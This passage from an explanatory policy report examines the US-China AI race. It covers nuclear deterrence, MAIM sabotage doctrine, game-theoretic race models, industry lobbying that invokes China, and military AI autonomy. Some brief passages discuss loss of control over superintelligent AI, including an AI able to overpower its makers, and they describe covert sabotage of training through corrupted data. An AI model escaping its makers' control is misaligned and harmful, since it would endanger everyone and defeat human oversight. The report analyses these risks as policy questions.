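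The explanation fits the United States less well. CGSR also observes that Washington has not changed its strategic forces in response to the Chinese and Russian build-ups, and infers that if policymakers are worried, they have not been worried enough to act. If fear for the second strike were the main reason for urgency about AI, Beijing should sound more alarmed, since it has the smaller arsenal and the noisier submarines, but most of the alarmed language has come from Washington.

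## Would superintelligence make nuclear deterrence irrelevant?

Doubts about disarming strikes rest on particular obstacles, such as the weak batteries of underwater drones and decoys that look like warheads on radar. A superintelligence might find ways round these obstacles that no human engineer has thought of. Some writers therefore argue that the first state to build one could neutralise its rivals' nuclear arsenals, however well hidden. If that is true, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI faces an existential threat.

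### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, explains that Bostrom meant technology good enough for "complete world domination." In the scenario Wang describes, an AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, perhaps within weeks or hours. Its owner then cripples a rival's command systems, or pulls so far ahead in science that nobody can catch up.

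In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this idea to the United States and China in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human. They would make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and states without them would soon be fighting with obsolete weapons.

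Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

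Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so its defeat in the Gulf War doesn't show how a state could lose its nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner's argument that this could happen relies on weapons that nobody has built. He suggests that millions of mouse-sized drones might slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and that robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also allows for inventions that nobody can foresee, such as a way to switch off all nuclear weapons remotely.

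Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome simple countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues respond that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but this gives no reason to expect an invention that disarms nuclear powers, let alone within months of the first superintelligence.

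### How a few months could matter

Aschenbrenner's figures give a rough idea of how long a decisive lead would have to be. If a century of progress takes ten years, technology is advancing ten times as fast as usual. A two-year lead then equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about the technological gap in the Gulf War. A three-month lead, close to Graylin's estimate of the present gap between American and Chinese models, equals only two and a half years. For three months to equal 20 years, technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as usual.

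Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if AI improves itself so quickly that those months separate a roughly human-level system from a far superior one. The leading country would not have time to build vast robot factories, so he suggests it might win by hacking enemy forces or threatening enemy leaders with small drone swarms. Anyone who expects this has good reason to treat a three-month lag as a threat to a country's survival, because the country behind might never get the chance to catch up.

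Dan Wang doubts that a lead would last. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and he notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal American algorithms or even finished models, which would make it harder for any country to dominate for long.

### Deterrence by sabotage

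*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance," a state could overpower its rivals' conventional forces or wreck their infrastructure, but the rivals' nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance too and leave rivals at that state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

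Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt had chaired NSCAI. Schmidt still wanted the United States to compete hard in chips and drones, but he and his co-authors warned that a bid for total dominance could provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and possibly dominate everyone else. They conclude that rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), and think it already describes the relationship between AI powers.

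A worried state would begin with espionage and could then move to covert sabotage. For example, a bribed insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying a data centre to protect it could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

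Hendrycks and colleagues therefore criticise the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project. They write that China could see such a site from space and would not wait quietly for the United States to finish. To keep MAIM stable, they want governments to make clear which projects they would respond to and how, build data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection. To protect a site's secrets, AI systems might do some of the inspecting and report only whether the site had kept to the rules.

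### Why sabotage may not keep the peace

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make missiles unnecessary, and say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. That is a good answer about espionage, but a company that discovers a spoiled training run can start again, so sabotage might only delay a project.

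There is also no obvious moment to attack. A government can recognise a nuclear explosion, but it might not know that a rival was six months from superintelligence. Inspections would help, although a state that believed it was about to win would have good reason to refuse them. Mazarr, of RAND, fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack.

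Mazarr's most important objection is that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. MAD helped keep the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first. False alarms matter much more under MAIM because a saboteur has to act before the danger is certain, while a government with a secure second strike can wait until it is certain that an attack has happened.

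Nuclear arsenals also make sabotage riskier. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this might change if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, since the United States once risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The threat of sabotage might also fail to prevent sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game where cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each does best by sabotaging the other. The rivalry becomes less stable when the model includes "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. Adding shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

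Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep pace with China, and make its own infrastructure harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster instead of winning or slowing the race. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no single breakthrough would let one country dominate, and there would be much less reason for MAIM. But he admits that leaders who expected a sudden leap might still act rashly.

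### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to compare the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike. It has a chance p of disarming its rival and winning a prize worth V. Otherwise it suffers damage D from retaliation. Acting costs I in either case, so the strike is worth

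pV − (1 − p)D − I.

If waiting preserves the peace, and peace counts as zero, the strike pays only when the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − p)D)/p.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize has to exceed 102 for a first strike to be worthwhile if the chance of disarming the rival, p, is 50 per cent, and 910 if it is 10 per cent. Hiding weapons better lowers p, which makes a first strike less attractive. More destructive retaliation also makes it less attractive. If D rises to 200, the threshold at 50 per cent rises from 102 to 202.

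In the AGI race, let q be the chance that the AI does what its makers intend. If it does not, the catastrophe costs both countries D, whichever of them built it. In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize:

- The country that deploys first can expect qV − (1 − q)D − I.
- The country that comes second can expect −(1 − q)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country subtracts one from the other to decide whether to go first. Going first is better whenever qV is greater than I. With I = 1 and q = 0.5, going first is better for any prize V above 2, whether the catastrophe would be a loss of 100 or a million.

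Suppose the prize is worth 50 and the catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. Going first is then worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, which is less bad than the −50 from coming second. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes, here from 2 to 102, at which a country deploys AGI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. A worse catastrophe widens this range without discouraging the race.

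A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its AI has a 60 per cent chance of behaving well and its rival's only 50 per cent, going first lowers the chance of damage from 50 to 40 per cent. In this example, the country would deploy an AGI that brought it no benefit, just to stop its rival from deploying first.

These results depend heavily on what happens when a country waits. Waiting means peace in the nuclear case, but in the AGI case the rival deploys its AI, so the danger is there anyway. If neither country deployed, each would get zero, which is far better than −26 or −50. A country that was certain its rival was about to launch nuclear missiles could not count on peace by waiting either. Tan is open about assuming that the rival will deploy, and describes a race already under way in which each side assumes the other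 will accelerate. The model shows how dangerous such a race could be, but not that two countries must start one.

### What the loser would keep

Tan also assumes that the country that comes second gets almost nothing, because AGI would give the winner "absolute domination." This is the claim in dispute, and Tan takes it from Bostrom rather than deriving it from the model. A country that lost the race but kept its second-strike capability would probably also keep much of its economy, and could later build its own AGI.

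Tan's equations can allow for this by giving the second country a share S of the prize. Going first is then better than coming second when the prize exceeds I/((1 − 2S)q). The table shows the result for I = 1, D = 100 and q = 0.5.

| Loser's share of the prize | Prize above which going first beats coming second | Prize above which going first beats nobody deploying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 102 |
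| 25% | 4 | 136 |
| 40% | 10 | 170 |
| 49.5% | 200 | 202 |

In this model, giving the loser a modest share of the prize hardly slows the race. The suicide region nearly vanishes only when the two countries split the prize almost equally, and a nuclear arsenal could not guarantee either country half the wealth from AGI. Two countries with secure arsenals might therefore still race recklessly, but for wealth and rank. Arsenals should also shrink the prize, because a winner that cannot dominate its rival has less to gain.

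In Tan's equations, a country that comes second to a well-behaved AGI gets zero, the same value as peace in the nuclear example. The equations include no separate penalty for being conquered, so Tan's formal result does not depend on the loser's destruction and cannot show that losing would be fatal.

Tan suggests a treaty under which the winner shares its gains, and a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Monitoring could help while both countries were far from AGI. But when AGI was close, a country that learned it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan would combine monitoring with sharing the gains.

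### When holding back can be stable

People who favour racing often argue that if the United States does not build AGI, China will. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that this argument treats the race as a game in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The post rejects that view, while *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when it would be correct.

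In one model of the race to develop AGI, two countries each choose between a cautious and an accelerated programme. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, which is smaller but above zero. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to account for dangers such as loss of control or new weapons. When both are cautious, neither gains by accelerating alone as long as (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c.

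Suppose the winner's payoff A is 100, the loser's payoff B is 20 and x is 20 per cent. A country that accelerates while its rival is cautious raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. Since winning is worth 80 more than losing, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the shared cost is above 24, neither country gains by abandoning caution alone, and if it is lower, both are tempted to accelerate. If a nuclear arsenal and a strong economy let the loser keep 60 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating falls to 12. Unlike in Tan's model, protecting the loser makes restraint noticeably easier even when the loser gets much less than the winner.

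However, restraint is never the only stable outcome. Once one country has accelerated, both face the loss c whatever the second country does, so c no longer affects the second country's decision, just as the catastrophe doesn't affect decisions in Tan's model. The models differ mainly in that Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose caution together, while Tan's race begins after that chance has passed.

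This helps separate structural from perceived pressure. If the temptation is larger than the shared cost, a country loses by being cautious even when its rival is cautious too, and the pressure is structural. If the temptation is smaller, a country has reason to accelerate only because it thinks its rival will, so the pressure is perceived. In practice, nobody can measure A, B or c, so leaders have to guess. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same guesses, which is unlikely for two governments that disagree about how powerful AGI would be.

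In another version of the model, the countries choose again in each round, and AGI might arrive at any time. Restraint is easier while AGI seems distant, because cautious development still brings ordinary benefits and a country that cheats can expect its rival to accelerate in response. Restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because the countries have less future cooperation to lose. They also need to monitor each other, because a country can punish cheating only if it detects it.

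### Could racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumptions behind the case for racing and argues that they are reasons not to race. Superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if it undermined rivals' nuclear deterrents too suddenly for them to catch up. An American project that could do this would threaten the survival of China and Russia, so both would have a strong reason to attack it before it was finished.

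The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then they would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. It could try to hide the project, although huge data centres and their electricity use are hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Success would also be dangerous, because an AI that could overpower nuclear-armed states could overpower its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it might be able to ignore Congress and the courts, and the United States could lose its democracy.

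Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race: a rival could win it, it could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. Competition also takes time and money away from safety research. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence, and would then either accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses.

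Aschenbrenner replies that a country with a long lead could use some of it, perhaps six months, to make its AI safe, while a country only two months ahead could not. This is a fair point, but trying to get a long lead may make the rival hurry too. The pressure could also lead officials to accept more danger. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control.

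Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. But if racing alone were worth 9.5 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 67 per cent. The case for restraint is therefore much weaker for leaders who think they could win safely.

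Katzke and Futerman want the two countries to build trust by checking that neither is developing superintelligence. They expect such a project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That seems too optimistic, because companies train their most advanced commercial models in the same kind of data centres, on the same kind of chips. An inspector could count the chips fairly easily, but would also have to work out what the company was building with them.

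## Who gains from describing AI as a race for survival?

Few politicians who treat AI competition as a matter of survival explain how a rival could use AI to disarm a nuclear power. They may not need to if talk of survival already leads to money or lighter regulation at home. According to this explanation, people keep describing AI as a race for survival because it helps them, whether or not the danger is real.

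Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, on what she called an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The article draws on *When the chips are down* (April 2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors about how technology companies have used fear of China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper for their claim that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), also paid for some of the institutes that the article describes as shaping policy.

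### How companies brought the argument to Washington

In 2017, after China published its AI plan, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS warned in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that the United States faced a contest at least as important as the space race. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

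Mark Zuckerberg has used competition with China as an argument against regulation. In 2018, when senators questioned him about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he said that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the notes he had prepared, which included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2016, he had been courting the Chinese government and had gone for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square.

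Military suppliers had a more direct interest. Palantir and Scale AI both pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir has won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, so the warnings from Palantir and Scale AI may not have caused the increase, but both companies profited from it. General-purpose AI companies have since joined them as suppliers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) mentions Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

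Several members of NSCAI, the congressional commission on AI, came from companies that sell computing services to the government, so the industry had a role in writing official advice. The commissioners recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties with commercial suppliers. Transformer's description of the commission as "stacked with industry insiders" is fair, but its academics and former officials approved the report too. The report also called for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, which would reduce some American manufacturers' sales.

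Some of the people who wrote the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022 had worked at the commission or at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their ideas reached government mainly through think tanks and philanthropy rather than company lobbyists, but these two routes are hard to separate. Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic.

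By 2025 companies were using the argument to support almost any request. The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that America "Must Win the AI War." OpenAI's comments on the administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright limits on training data. Citing the same threat for every proposal does not help a government choose among them.

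### State laws and a cancelled ceremony

The companies have most persistently targeted regulation by individual American states. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The governor vetoed the bill. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China," according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). Despite this argument, the ban did not become law.

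Companies and investors then turned to elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support "the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that might help China achieve AI superiority. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes such funds as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the November 2026 elections. But *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) found that the spending reflected political divisions within the industry.

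On 21 May 2026, the White House cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. Under the order, developers could have volunteered to let government agencies examine powerful models up to 90 days before release. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump explained that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

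David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had called him that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become compulsory in practice and slow American companies down. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a source who gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation." If that is right, Trump cited China as his reason but acted because he dislikes regulation.

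Sacks's objection had some merit, because a 90-day review could last about as long as the whole American lead if Graylin's estimate of that lead is right. But a company could still work on its next model during a pre-release review, and could have declined to take part if it disliked the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the system. The White House released a version of the order twelve days later, so the telephone calls delayed the policy but did not stop it.

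### Giving up regulation in the name of security

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the bargain in which governments try to win the AI race first and regulate later. Its supporters believe that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than safety rules do. Abiri thinks this argument turns an ordinary policy choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival with only one patriotic answer. That benefits companies, which avoid oversight, and politicians, who get a simple story.

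Abiri argues that the bargain makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a lead gained through deregulation lasts, safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. If each assumption had a 60 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three being true would be about 22 per cent.

His evidence is strongest on the first assumption. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and nearly twelve times as much private investment in AI in 2024. He is less convincing on how much regulation hinders innovation, because much of the research concerns environmental standards, and an AI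 company might respond differently from a car maker.

A short lead can also be an argument for racing. If the United States is only a few months ahead, a modest delay could let a rival overtake it. Abiri answers that a lead so easily lost was never worth much. This works well against someone who wants a larger share of the market, but not against Aschenbrenner, who thinks a few months could be decisive if AI improves itself fast enough. To answer him, Abiri has to argue instead that companies in such a hurry would deploy systems nobody could control.

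### A race that nobody can finish

Arbel and Tokson, also law professors, add that advances spread quickly even when a company keeps its methods secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra computing power working through a problem before it answers. The release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with its models in order to train their own. Leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy.

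Arbel and Tokson argue that to win the AI race permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. A secure nuclear arsenal is meant to prevent all three. Without such a victory, an American lead in AI is valuable in the same way as a lead in any other industry, and governments still weigh the costs and benefits of regulating medicines and cars. Calling AI a race for survival lets companies avoid that weighing of costs and benefits, and few lobbyists would benefit from pointing out that American nuclear-armed submarines limit what China could do with better AI.

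Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, accepts that the competition is real but doubts that it is a single contest. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the United States could keep its lead in the most advanced models and in computing power, where American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's total and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. China could lead in spreading cheaper models abroad and putting AI into factories and machines. He expects a lopsided world with two AI powers, neither of which wins outright.

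Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, among them the races to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and to shape the technology that other countries use. This variety is politically convenient because each company can stress the race that suits its business.

| Company | What it has asked for | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
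| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports to China | Chinese rivals with less computing power |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | A larger market |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Contracts |
| OpenAI | Faster building and looser copyright rules | Cheaper and quicker training |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No SB 1047 | Fewer duties for the companies it invests in |

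### When the story creates the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up their point, arguing that even a "mere narrative" of a race makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. Large language models, which now dominate the subject, barely existed at the time.

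Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. If he is right, competition with China gives these companies a more respectable reason to hurry than the fear of losing customers to each other.

Describing AI as a race can also weaken advocates of caution in China. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI action plan. A Chinese participant told her group that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One conversation is slight evidence, but it shows how a slogan written for American voters could add to perceived pressure in Beijing.

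### What officials gain in both countries

American agencies can use the rivalry to win money and responsibilities. A presenter on the podcast Computer Says Maybe argues that the promise to beat China brings "effectively blank checks" from Congress. That is an exaggeration, at least for the years up to 2024, when the Pentagon's AI request was well under 1 per cent of its budget. Agencies also compete with each other. During negotiations over the May 2026 order, the Commerce Department wanted to keep its leading role in testing models, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. Here an agency stood to gain from treating AI as dangerous rather than from deregulating it.

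Evidence about China is thinner, because officials there do not debate policy in public. The Ministry of Science and Technology may have stood to regain influence by presenting AI as vital in the 2017 plan. Scientists can appeal for support in a similar way. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers."

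Chinese companies have gained some regulatory relief. The final rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, dropped the draft's requirement that every service obtain a licence in advance. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage over foreign rivals. But the rules kept security assessments and required companies to uphold "core socialist values." The party evidently wanted faster development, but not enough to loosen its control over what people read.

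Beijing's campaign for self-reliance helps some Chinese companies and hurts others. When the government made companies ask permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, Chinese chip makers kept customers they might have lost, while AI developers had to manage with weaker hardware. Like any army, the People's Liberation Army could use American advances to argue for a bigger budget, but it publishes too little to show whether it does. Any Chinese institutions that have used the rivalry to demand a crash programme have not yet got one. Transformer finds no concerted state effort to pool the country's computing power. The Chinese company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

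### Why the alarm may be sincere

Companies can profit from warnings about Chinese AI even when the warnings are true. Chinese AI was improving, but Scale AI would have wanted Pentagon contracts either way. Profit also doesn't easily explain the chip controls. New restrictions in 2025 were expected to cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter, more than 40 times what the industry's donors spent on the midterm elections. Companies probably wouldn't have invented a threat that did so much damage to the richest of them.

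The disagreement over exports has continued under Trump. Anthropic wants tighter controls, while Nvidia calls them misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks prefers Chinese AI to run on American chips because he thinks cutting China off would encourage it to make better ones. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift towards exports partly to business leaders who had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls. Companies seem to influence the government's China policy more than its fear of China.

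Officials had their own reasons for concern. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that by 2021 and 2022 he and his colleagues expected AI to become much more powerful as developers used more computing power, so chips would matter a great deal. They made this forecast about the technology before ChatGPT turned AI into a mass market, and AI did become much more powerful. Axios reporters found senior Biden officials "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from getting ahead.

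Companies also found an audience that was already worried. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) places the talk about AI within a wider revival of comparisons between China and the Soviet Union. Some analysts well outside Silicon Valley agree that the stakes are high. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for anyone else. Yet it also finds that openly available models catch up with the best ones within months, so it is unclear what being first would secure.

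Ordinary voters are a less likely source of the pressure. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. Politicians who cite China as a reason to oppose testing seem to be responding to someone other than their own supporters.

### How to tell sincere alarm from useful alarm

People's private remarks are better evidence of what they believe than their speeches. The Biden officials' remarks to Axios suggest real fear, although the officials knew they were talking to reporters. Internal memos would be stronger evidence, particularly if they showed someone asking for proof of a Chinese programme before citing it in a request for money.

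Another sign is whether a person's view of China changes with their interests, as Zuckerberg's did between 2016 and 2018. Wang's record is more mixed. The same year he told Trump to win the AI war, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that a bid for dominance could provoke an attack. That warning did not obviously help his company sell software to the Pentagon.

Sincere people should also make the sacrifices their beliefs require, but this test can mislead. Anthropic gives up little by supporting export controls, because it does not sell chips. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his warning about China. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. He has backed his forecast with money, which suggests that he believes it, but he now also profits when other people believe it.

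A company's security reveals more about what it fears. A company that thought China might dominate the world with stolen AI would protect its models even if this slowed its work. According to Arbel and Tokson, the defences of American AI companies are often too weak to keep out skilled government hackers. This is hard to reconcile with fear for the nation's survival, and easier to explain if each company is more afraid of falling behind the others.

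## Which military decisions have states handed to AI, and which have they kept?

Armed forces let machines decide when to fire long before there was talk of an AI race. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without a sailor's approval. ARI, an American group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, calls autonomy in lethal weapons "a half-century-old reality." As far as outsiders can tell, no government has allowed software to launch nuclear weapons without human approval.

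Most military AI does much less than the Phalanx. To attack a target, an army has to find it, identify it, choose to attack it and fire. It can automate some of these steps and keep people in charge of the others.

| What the software does | What people still decide | Examples in use |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses data and makes recommendations | What to do with the results | Sorting drone footage, managing supplies |
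| Selects targets under supervision | Whether to approve each attack | AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war |
| Attacks without further approval | When and where to switch it on, and sometimes whether to stop it | Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot air defences, the Harpy drone |

### From air defence to the Iran war

Armies and navies have let machines attack without human approval mostly when a person would be too slow to stop an incoming missile. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air defences since at least the 1980s. Crews have seldom used the automatic modes in combat, but there have still been accidents. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down friendly aircraft.

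The Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why one fired. ARI warns that machine-learning systems are different because they learn from examples, and can produce wrong results with high confidence when a battlefield doesn't resemble their training data. Air defence is also a simpler task than most weapons are used for, since there are few civilians in the path of a missile over open sea. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, operates with more autonomy. It circles over an area, detects enemy radar and dives into the source without anyone approving that particular target.

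Newer AI has mainly helped people choose targets. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. According to press reports cited by ARI, US forces used Maven in the Iran war with Anthropic's Claude model built into it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the war's first four weeks, or about 360 a day.

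The American military confirmed that it had used AI tools and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The pace of the strikes does not disprove this, since if 20 officers were on duty at all times, each would have had 80 minutes per target. But targets may have arrived in bursts, and an officer who has seen the software get 50 targets right may not check the next one carefully. ARI reports that targeting errors occurred and that it remains unclear whether analysts had the capacity to check the AI's recommendations. It wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. That might be enough time to cancel an obvious mistake, but not to find out who is inside a building.

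There can be little difference between recommending a target and choosing it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense because several programs that each only make recommendations can together settle everything except the final approval.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

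The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

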